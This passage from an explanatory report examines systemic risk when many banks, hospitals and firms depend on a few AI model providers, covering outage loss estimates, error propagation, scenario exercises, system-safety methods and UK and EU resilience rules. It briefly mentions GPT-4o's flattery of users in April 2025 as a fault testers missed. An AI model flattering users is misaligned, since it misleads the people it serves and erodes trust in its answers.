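The last two don't overlap, even though Parametrix counted only one country. They may cover different companies or different kinds of loss. Insured losses were much lower partly because many companies restored their systems before their waiting periods ended, which Guy Carpenter says are typically four to 12 hours. Fortune (2024) also reported Guy Carpenter's estimate that the outage affected fewer than 1% of companies worldwide with cyber insurance.

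None of these figures was forecast before the event. Some modelling companies had considered only malicious attacks. Guy Carpenter had to adapt existing scenarios by changing the outage length and the number of affected computers to match what had happened, and by removing costs that arise only after an attack. It concluded that medium-sized events like this one are harder to model than extreme ones, and that modellers' results differ more for them. That is discouraging for AI, because AI service outages so far have lasted hours.

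A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US, for *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on*, that the financial effect on insurers had been negligible. This fits the lower estimates better than the higher ones, but it is an impression, not a count of claims. Claims would be even less useful for checking forecasts of short AI outages. The outages of 3 September 2026 all ended within four hours, so under typical policies most customers' losses would never have become claims.

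### Why a wrong answer spreads differently

A model's wrong answer can spread because people and other programs use it, whereas a crashed computer produces nothing to pass on. If a model puts the wrong date for a scan in a discharge letter, a clerk may copy the date into the hospital's calendar, and a family doctor and a patient transport service may copy it again, so repairing the model won't correct every record. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a similar danger, that biased outputs from one leading model could affect hiring, lending and online content moderation at once.

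The loss from a crash depends mainly on how long repairs take. The loss from wrong answers depends on how long nobody notices. If N is the number of answers a day, e the share that are wrong, d the share of those that people catch, and D the number of days before someone repairs the fault, the number of wrong answers that get through is

N × e × (1 − d) × D.

In the earlier example, 200 banks together send 100,000 letters a day, and one in 500 is faulty. If clerks catch 90% of the faulty letters, 20 a day reach customers. Over 30 days, the time Anthropic took to fix its routing error in 2025, 600 would reach customers. If clerks catch only half, 3,000 would. The method that detected failing hospital services in 2024 would not detect this failure, because every service would still respond.

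The inoperability model would also miss the loss. All the letters go out on time, so the banks' output looks normal, and the model would calculate no direct loss and no knock-on effects. A forecaster could instead count the hours staff later spend on corrections, but would need to know how many errors come to light. That count would still leave out the harm from errors nobody discovers.

### Scenarios for an AI provider's failure

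Nobody appears to have published an estimate of the losses that an AI provider's failure would cause across several sectors and checked it against a real event. Several papers argue that such a failure could spread. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, warned of systemic risks if one model or a few served the whole economy, and *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) argues that minor defects in a foundation model can affect everything built on it. Neither argument shows how large the losses would be.

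Practical methods for assessing the risk tend to cover only one organisation. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) offers ways to test how AI agents fail together, but only where a single organisation controls them all. It leaves out how severe the failures would be because that depends on what each organisation does with its agents, but a forecast across sectors needs that information.

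Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* describes a 2025 meeting at which Guy Carpenter staff said that two insurance modellers, CyberCube and Cyence, thought AI was not yet used widely enough, or important enough to companies' revenue, to count as a single point of failure. CyberCube has since changed its view and treats AI as one in its 2026 report. Laux and colleagues list events that insurers should consider, including an outage at Anthropic or another provider, a flawed model version that many deployers use, and the withdrawal of a model, but they give no probabilities or loss amounts.

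*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) gives one reason why such numbers are hard to produce. A fault in a model, unlike a hurricane, has no trigger outside the insured companies and no obvious scale of severity. This argument is convincing for wrong answers but less so for outages, which could reasonably be measured by the number of failed requests and the hours of downtime. Bolivar's *Gallagher Re identifies systemic risk from AI model failures* describes a report by the reinsurance broker, which similarly concluded that existing methods handle correlated AI losses poorly. A map of suppliers would also miss some events, such as a single court ruling that makes thousands of otherwise unconnected companies liable for what their AI does, an example from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*.

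Organisations that lack probabilities can still run *scenario exercises*, in which staff receive a script of a failure and work out, hour by hour, what they would do. The bank could use three real events as scripts. The table assumes that the bank has no backup model, that its clerks work eight hours a day, and that without the tool they write 150 of the day's 500 letters by hand.

| | Outage | Withdrawal | Faulty answers |
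|---|---|---|---|
| Real event | Grok, 3 September 2026 | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Claude's routing error, August 2025 |
| Length in the script | 3 hours 37 minutes | Three weeks | 30 days |
| Late letters | About 160 | 5,250 | None |
| Other harm | Little | Customers complain again about the delay | At first, about four letters a day come from the wrong servers |

At their hurried pace of 50 extra letters a day, the clerks would clear the backlog from the outage in four working days and the backlog from the withdrawal in 105, or about five months. The bank would almost certainly find another model before then, so the script shows the value of finding one in the first week.

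An exercise run by one bank cannot show how a failure would spread, because the bank assumes that everyone else is working normally. If a hospital, a shop and the software company took part too, they might find that they had all chosen the same backup. The result still depends on the script and on what the participants know. If nobody taking part knows that two providers share a data centre, the exercise will not reveal it.

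Researchers could use the next long outage to test a map of which AI products depend on which providers. Beforehand, they could publish a list of 100 products that should fail if a certain provider fails and 100 that should keep working. Afterwards, they could check the list against the products' status pages. If 70 of the first group and ten of the second reported errors, the map would clearly be better than guesswork. Testing a forecast of the losses as well would require records that only the customers have, such as how many letters a bank sent late that week.

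## Why system-wide failure is little studied, and what regulators require

A prediction method has stated inputs, so that others can repeat it, and produces a forecast before the event that can be compared with what happened. One such method, for part of the problem, would be to publish a list of products expected to fail if a certain provider has an outage, and to check the list after one occurs. A paper that warns of a flaw spreading from one model to many sectors may well be right, but a warning alone doesn't meet this standard.

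### Which parts of the problem have a prediction method

| What someone wants to predict | Best-checked method | What researchers checked it against |
|---|---|---|
| How often a new model will misbehave in known ways | Williams and colleagues' simulated conversations | Real ChatGPT conversations after release |
| How risky the worst of many queries will be | Jones and colleagues' line through the highest scores | Larger sets of test queries |
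| Which questions a model will get wrong | Zhou and colleagues' ratings of what each question demands | Benchmarks left out of the training |
| Which pairs of models will fail together | Tieman and Markou's comparison of writing | Ten benchmarks, with weak results |
| When a provider will have an outage or withdraw a model | None | |
| What one failure would cost several sectors | Models made for cloud outages and other disasters | No AI failure |

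Only the first method has passed a check against real use, and that check covered ChatGPT users, not banks or hospitals. The next three make numerical forecasts from stated inputs, but researchers have checked those forecasts only on test questions. For the last two questions, nobody appears to have published a forecast about AI and then checked it.

The claim that there is little research is therefore out of date for the behaviour of single models. It is still largely right about failures that reach many organisations through one shared part, which Bengio's report was describing. A provider can now estimate, with some large errors, how often its next model will misuse a web browser, but it has no tested way to estimate how many banks and hospitals would stop work if it suddenly withdrew that model.

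For mitigation, the equivalent standard is a measured reduction in harm. Knight and Leveson measured one for voting among programs, and Pandey and Singh measured one for passing a conversation to a backup, but both results apply to a single user of the programs or models. No public test shows whether the backups would keep working if thousands of deployers switched to them in the same minute.

It is reasonable to require that methods for predicting rare failures be checked against real events, because the methods can be tested on smaller, more common ones. Engineers can't wait a few centuries to check an estimate of a hundred-year flood, but they can check the same method on smaller floods. AI services have plenty of small outages that could be used in the same way.

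Counting papers or research grants would test more directly whether system-wide failure is little studied, but the result would depend on what was counted. Studies of bank contagion, cloud insurance and programs written separately in the 1980s are all relevant, but none is about foundation models. Even a large number of papers might not change the last two rows of the table.

### Who has the data

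To forecast how a failure would spread, researchers need to know who uses which model and for what. Providers know their direct customers, and cloud companies know who buys models through them. Both have commercial reasons to keep this information private.

Central banks can ask for confidential information, but so far they depend heavily on what financial firms know about their own suppliers. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system, plans to monitor AI through a survey of firms, the AI Consortium, and market and supervisory intelligence (*Financial Stability in Focus*).

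The Consortium has had trouble getting data too. Its workshop on concentration based part of its analysis on members' survey of their own professional network, according to the Bank of England's minutes for June 2026. The attendance list for the June meeting includes a member from Amazon's cloud business and apologies from one at Microsoft, but nobody from Anthropic, Google or OpenAI. The Consortium, which the Bank set up, was therefore studying dependence on model providers largely without the companies that know most about it.

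Secrecy prevents outsiders from doing the research, but providers could publish more of their own. OpenAI used its records of ChatGPT conversations to forecast misbehaviour, and it could presumably use its customer records to estimate how many hospitals would lose a service in an outage. It may have done so privately, but a provider has little to gain from publishing how much its customers would lose if its service failed.

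### Who bears the loss

A provider whose service fails may have to refund fees and may lose some customers, but it usually doesn't pay for every late letter or missed scan further down the supply chain. Economists call a cost that falls on other people an *externality*, and they expect companies to spend too little on preventing it.

Let K be the yearly cost of a precaution, Δp the amount by which it reduces the yearly chance of a serious failure, H the total harm from such a failure, and s the share of that harm the provider bears. The precaution is worth its cost to society if

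Δp × H > K,

but it pays for the provider only if

s × Δp × H > K.

Suppose the precaution costs £1 million a year and reduces the annual chance of a failure that would do £200 million of harm from 3% to 1%. It prevents an average of £4 million of harm a year. If the provider bears 10% of the harm, it saves only £400,000 a year, so it loses money by taking the precaution. It would come out ahead only if it bore more than 25% of the harm.

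Research has a similar problem because many people can benefit from the same result. If a map of AI dependencies costs £2 million and is worth £50,000 to each of 200 banks, the banks together gain £10 million from it. But no single bank will pay for it, and each would prefer that the others did. A joint body can split the cost among them. British finance already has one that might do this, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group. The Bank of England co-chairs the group, according to the Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*.

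This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. British firms' untested exit plans are consistent with underinvestment, but a bank might also leave a plan untested because it considers the supplier reliable. Vipra and Korinek argue that a concentrated market may instead lead providers to take more account of the risks, because strong competitive pressure may cause them to release products too quickly and spend less on safety research.

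However, customers with no alternative can't punish an unreliable provider by leaving. Vipra and Korinek suggest that regulators may need to treat the most advanced providers somewhat like public utilities, with standards for reliability and for interoperability, which would make it easier to switch providers. Such standards would limit the damage from some failures even if nobody had predicted them.

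### One model at a time

Developers mostly test a model to decide whether to release it. That decision doesn't depend on whether the model makes the same mistakes as a rival's, so they have little reason to measure the overlap. This was probably a good explanation for the lack of research in 2024, but it is weaker now because leaderboards hold answers from hundreds of models to the same questions, and researchers have begun to compare the errors.

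Regulators also tend to look at one firm at a time. The Consortium's workshop on contagion proposed that supervisors ask whether each firm can use AI systems safely and also whether the wider financial system can observe, test and contain their behaviour. Its members noted that the effects of a provider's outage could spread within minutes. Correlated errors might build up slowly and show up only when someone compares several firms.

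### Few large failures to learn from

No failure of a shared AI model appears to have done severe damage in many sectors at once, but organisations have relied on these models for only a few years. If such failures happen independently, three years without one are consistent with an average of one a century or, by the rule of three, up to one a year.

People can forecast rare failures, though rarity makes the forecasts hard to check. Engineers have studied nuclear accidents and dam failures in great detail although both are rare, partly because governments require it. Smaller AI and cloud failures happen often enough to help test forecasts. In November 2026 the Bank of England said outages at Microsoft's and Google's clouds showed that financial institutions need to avoid relying on a single provider of critical software (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as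 AI borrowing surges*). If researchers had had a list of expected failures for each provider, they could have used the same outages to test a forecast.

Of the four explanations, private data has the best direct evidence, because the Consortium had to rely on its members' contacts. Rarity explains the missing checks better than it explains the missing forecasts.

### The case for making each model more reliable

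Someone with a fixed budget might reasonably spend it on better models and leave the study of shared failures to others. A model that fails half as often also causes half as many shared failures, and it helps deployers that have no backup.

The earlier example of two providers supports this view. Each was down 1% of the time and a tenth of failures hit both, so the deployer had no working model about 0.11% of the time.

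| Change | Time without any model |
|---|---|
| No change | 0.11% |
| Halve the share of failures that hit both providers | 0.059% |
| Halve each provider's failure rate | 0.052% |

Halving the failure rate does slightly better and also halves downtime for every customer with only one provider, so it is the better choice if the two improvements cost the same.

Improving reliability and reducing the share of joint failures may not cost the same. A customer could sometimes reduce that share just by choosing a backup in a different data centre, if it knew where each model ran. Greater reliability also doesn't help when a model works but customers can't use it. For example, a more accurate Claude Fable 5 would have been just as unavailable during its suspension in June 2026.

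The strongest evidence for the reliability view is about faults that testers can recognise. Catching the faults they miss, such as GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025, requires monitoring models after release, which research on shared failures could improve.

### What system-safety engineers would do

*System safety* is the branch of engineering that looks for hazards in a whole system, including its people and rules, and designs controls for them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) argues that system safety has dealt with software accidents for decades and already offers many of the methods AI needs. Dobbe wrote the brief in response to Bengio's 2025 report, within about a week of its publication.

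Dobbe's main objection was that the report treated safety largely as the reliability of a model. The report's glossary defined a system as one or more AI models combined with parts such as a user interface or a content filter. This leaves out people and rules, such as the clerk who reads the draft and the rule for when it may be sent. The report's definition of safety centred on avoiding harmful outputs.

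He drew on the work of Nancy Leveson, who also tested N-version programming with John Knight. She holds that high reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. A highly accurate facial-recognition system can do great harm if someone uses it to persecute a minority. Weather forecasts for pilots are often wrong, but flying stays safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes.

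One of Leveson's methods, System-Theoretic Process Analysis, could be used for the hospital's discharge letters:

1. Name the losses to avoid, such as a patient missing a scan.
2. Draw who or what controls each step: the provider changes the model, the software company writes the instructions, and a doctor approves the letter.
3. List the ways each control could be missing, wrong or too late. The doctor might approve a letter without seeing the original date, for instance.
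4. Change the design so that these gaps no longer lead to the loss.

The hospital could print every date in words beside the date from its booking system without knowing how often the model misreads dates or which provider made it. This is a strong reason to doubt that mitigation has to wait for better prediction.

The method works best where somebody has authority over the whole system. A hospital can redesign its own letters, but nobody can redesign the work of every bank, hospital and shop that uses one model. Most of these organisations also couldn't draw the part of the diagram beyond their own supplier. The analysis lists ways in which things could go wrong but doesn't estimate how far a failure would spread. System safety therefore has tools for many of the separate parts, but it doesn't provide the missing map of how they connect.

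Dobbe went further and called safe general-purpose AI a contradiction in terms. He argued that a general-purpose model has so many possible uses that nobody can fully state what it should and shouldn't do. For many safety-critical jobs, he would use simpler, purpose-built systems. That would also reduce shared dependence, since a fault in a foundation model can't affect how a hospital reads dates if it uses an ordinary program for that. The argument is less persuasive for drafting letters, where the alternative would probably be a person.

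He also objected to the report's emphasis on users who mean no harm. He argued that once developers and deployers know a fault occurs in practice, it is foreseeable, and they shouldn't leave the public to catch it. The clerk who approves 50 drafts a day could easily get the blame for an error that the provider was better placed to prevent.

### Good AI and AI that a firm can do without

Some financial rules already cover the failure of a supplier. *The AI Resilience Gap*, a July 2026 paper by Jonathan Shelby of the University of Oxford, argues that firms often don't apply them to AI. One set of rules and standards covers whether an AI system is accurate, fair and well documented, and the other covers whether a service can continue without one of its parts. A bank with an excellent model can satisfy the first set and still be unable to operate if the model becomes unavailable.

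Shelby suggests that this happens partly because a model-risk team approves the AI system while a separate resilience team plans for floods and computer failures, and the two seldom share a list of what the bank depends on. This sounds right, but the paper supports it only with argument, not with a count of firms that work this way.

British rules require financial firms to identify their important services and set an *impact tolerance* for each, which is the most disruption the firm will accept. Firms must show that they can stay within it in severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose the bank treats complaint handling as an important service and decides that no reply may be more than five working days late. A three-hour outage would be within the tolerance because the clerks could clear the backlog in four days, but a three-week withdrawal of the AI model would exceed it.

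The date error would never breach this tolerance, because every letter goes out on time. Shelby therefore proposes that firms also set a limit on wrong answers and decide in advance when to stop using the model. If the bank's limit were one wrong date in 1,000 letters, then by the rule of three it would need about 3,000 correct letters in a row to show it was within the limit. That would take the bank six days if someone checked every date.

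The paper sorts AI systems by how much they matter and how replaceable they are:

- A *substitutable* system has an alternative that the firm can adopt in acceptable time.
- A *degradable* one can give way to something slower or simpler, such as clerks.
- An *irreducible* one has no workable replacement.

In one of Shelby's examples, a firm starts using an AI model instead of fixed rules to flag suspicious payments, and then scraps the rules. This makes the system irreducible, perhaps without anyone having decided that it should be. Shelby also writes that "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control".

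The scheme's weakness is that each firm judges replaceability for itself, without knowing how many others would switch to the same provider on the same day. Shelby acknowledges that connecting one firm's assessment to the correlation across a sector is an open problem, and that gradual changes are much harder to monitor when the model is behind a supplier's API. The paper uses invented examples and does not test whether the scheme reduces disruption.

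### What three sets of rules cover

The UK's critical third parties regime and the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) cover suppliers to the financial sector. The EU's AI Act has rules for developers of general-purpose models, whatever sector their customers are in.

| | UK critical third parties regime | DORA | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the companies | The Treasury | The EU's financial supervisory authorities | Models count if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, unless the provider shows otherwise; the European Commission can add more |
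| Are AI model developers included? | The four companies designated so far are cloud companies | The first list, from November 2025, has no company that mainly develops AI models | Yes |
| Data for the authorities | The supplier's map of what its services depend on; incident reports | Each financial firm's register of technology suppliers; reports of major incidents | Documentation and results of tests on the model; reports of serious incidents |
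| Tests | Severe scenarios and rehearsals of the response to an incident | Firms' own resilience tests, with simulated attacks on the most important firms | Evaluations of the model, including attempts to make it misbehave |

The UK Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. Parliament created this power in 2023, and the regulators' detailed rules took effect in January 2025. In April 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the Treasury for not committing to designate major AI and cloud companies by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, said the powers were "sitting unused", according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026).

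The Treasury has since begun to designate companies, but only cloud providers. The regime may still cover some AI models, because cloud providers resell them. However, its main duties apply to services whose failure could threaten the financial system, so they cover a resold model only if the financial sector depends on it that heavily. Neither Anthropic nor xAI is designated, so the regime did not require either to explain to British regulators whether the outages of 3 September 2026 had a common cause.

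DORA has applied since January 2025, and its registers are probably the closest any sector has to a map of dependence. A bank must list its contracts for technology services and, for services that support its critical or important functions, the main subcontractors. These entries may reveal a model provider that the bank relies on only through another supplier. The authorities used the registers to choose the 19 companies on their first list, including the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. They can inspect these companies, make recommendations to them and fine those that don't cooperate.

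An AI model that supports a financial service counts as technology under DORA, as Shelby points out, so banks have duties concerning it even when its developer is not on the list. But the registers classify services by broad type, such as software or cloud computing, and don't record which version of a model a bank uses. If the bank doesn't class its complaints tool as important, the tool's subcontractors may not appear. Hospitals don't appear in the registers because DORA covers only finance.

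The AI Act covers the developers of general-purpose models. Their duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but it has not postponed these duties. Providers of models with *systemic risk* must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

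The term "systemic risk" is broader here than in finance. It covers serious effects on health, safety, rights or society that come from a model's advanced capabilities and can spread widely. The definition includes a model's reach, and one sign of reach is having at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. This is one of the few places where a law about AI counts deployers. However, the count treats 10,000 restaurants the same as 10,000 hospitals, and doesn't consider what those users would do without the model.

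A code of practice that many providers have signed names four risks they must always assess: loss of control over AI, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A provider could add the simultaneous failure of its customers to this list, but the Act does not require it to list its customers by sector or to test whether their services could continue through an outage.

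The AI Act thus covers the companies relevant to this problem, but its requirements mainly concern their models. The two financial regimes' requirements concern continuity of service, but the companies designated under them are mostly cloud, data and IT firms. None of the three would produce a list of the banks and hospitals that one model's failure would affect.

### What the Bank of England's AI Consortium found

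The Consortium began work in May 2025 to gather industry views and inform the Bank's and the FCA's approach, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium*. Its conclusions are those of its members, not official policy. The Bank's minutes show that by October 2025 the Consortium's workshop on concentration had identified five risks: reliance on a few outside providers, disruption from model updates, limits on capacity, the lack of minimum standards and assurance for suppliers, and a shortage of skilled people in Britain.

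By June 2026 the workshop had concluded that concentration comes from the way AI is produced, especially in models and computing power, where there are few alternatives. Its survey of members' contacts also suggested that firms rely more on AI supplied as a finished online service than on models they host themselves. This makes switching harder, because the supplier controls both the model and the software around it. It is unclear how well a survey of contacts represents British finance, but the finding is consistent with the regulators' figures on bought-in systems.

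The Consortium published its final report late in the year. Börsen-Zeitung's *Bank of England* describes the report's tone as matter-of-fact and notes that the Consortium's members include staff of Amazon and Microsoft. The members wrote that concentration is not unique to AI, but that many organisations depend on comparatively few providers and resources. They expected the technology to spread faster than providers would become replaceable, and they called for more transparency.

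The Bank of England's *Summary of AI roundtables Feb 2026* (2026) reports that some participants thought switching AI supplier may become more difficult as firms build models into AI agents throughout their main business processes. Changing the model behind a drafting tool means testing its letters again. If an agent also looks up accounts, issues refunds and updates records, the firm has to test all of those too. If these participants are right, the gap between how much firms use AI and how easily they can change supplier will widen for a while. Several participants suggested that the Bank bring financial and technology firms together to agree minimum standards for AI suppliers.

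At the June meeting, Consortium members cautioned against trying to forecast specific outcomes and preferred wargaming, a kind of scenario exercise. But regulators must decide which suppliers to designate, and for that they need at least a rough estimate of how much would stop if each one failed. Members supported more standardised reporting of AI incidents and greater visibility across firms, which would both help with such estimates.

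Regulators disagree about how soon to introduce new rules. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, wrote on 30 September 2026 that more formal rules for AI may eventually develop. He said the authorities should first understand and test the technology and work out where they could credibly step in, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see ‘sharper correction’, Bank of England warns*. He was writing about AI and financial stability in general, with an emphasis on cyber threats.

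Three South African regulators are considering a more direct approach. They issued a joint discussion paper in December 2026, according to ITWeb's *Financial sector AI sprints ahead of rules*. In it, they ask what would happen if many institutions relied on the same model architecture, supplier or flow of data. HeadTopics' *SA Regulators Probe AI Vendor Concentration Risks in Finance* reports that they also raise the idea of a special category for systemically important AI service providers, similar to the one for large banks. These ideas are not yet rules, and the regulators are taking comments until 26 February 2027.

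Bailey's order is hard to apply to shared suppliers, because much of the information regulators would need to understand the dependence belongs to companies that have no duty to provide it. The EU's supervisors could identify the technology companies that its banks share because a law had first required every bank to keep a register.
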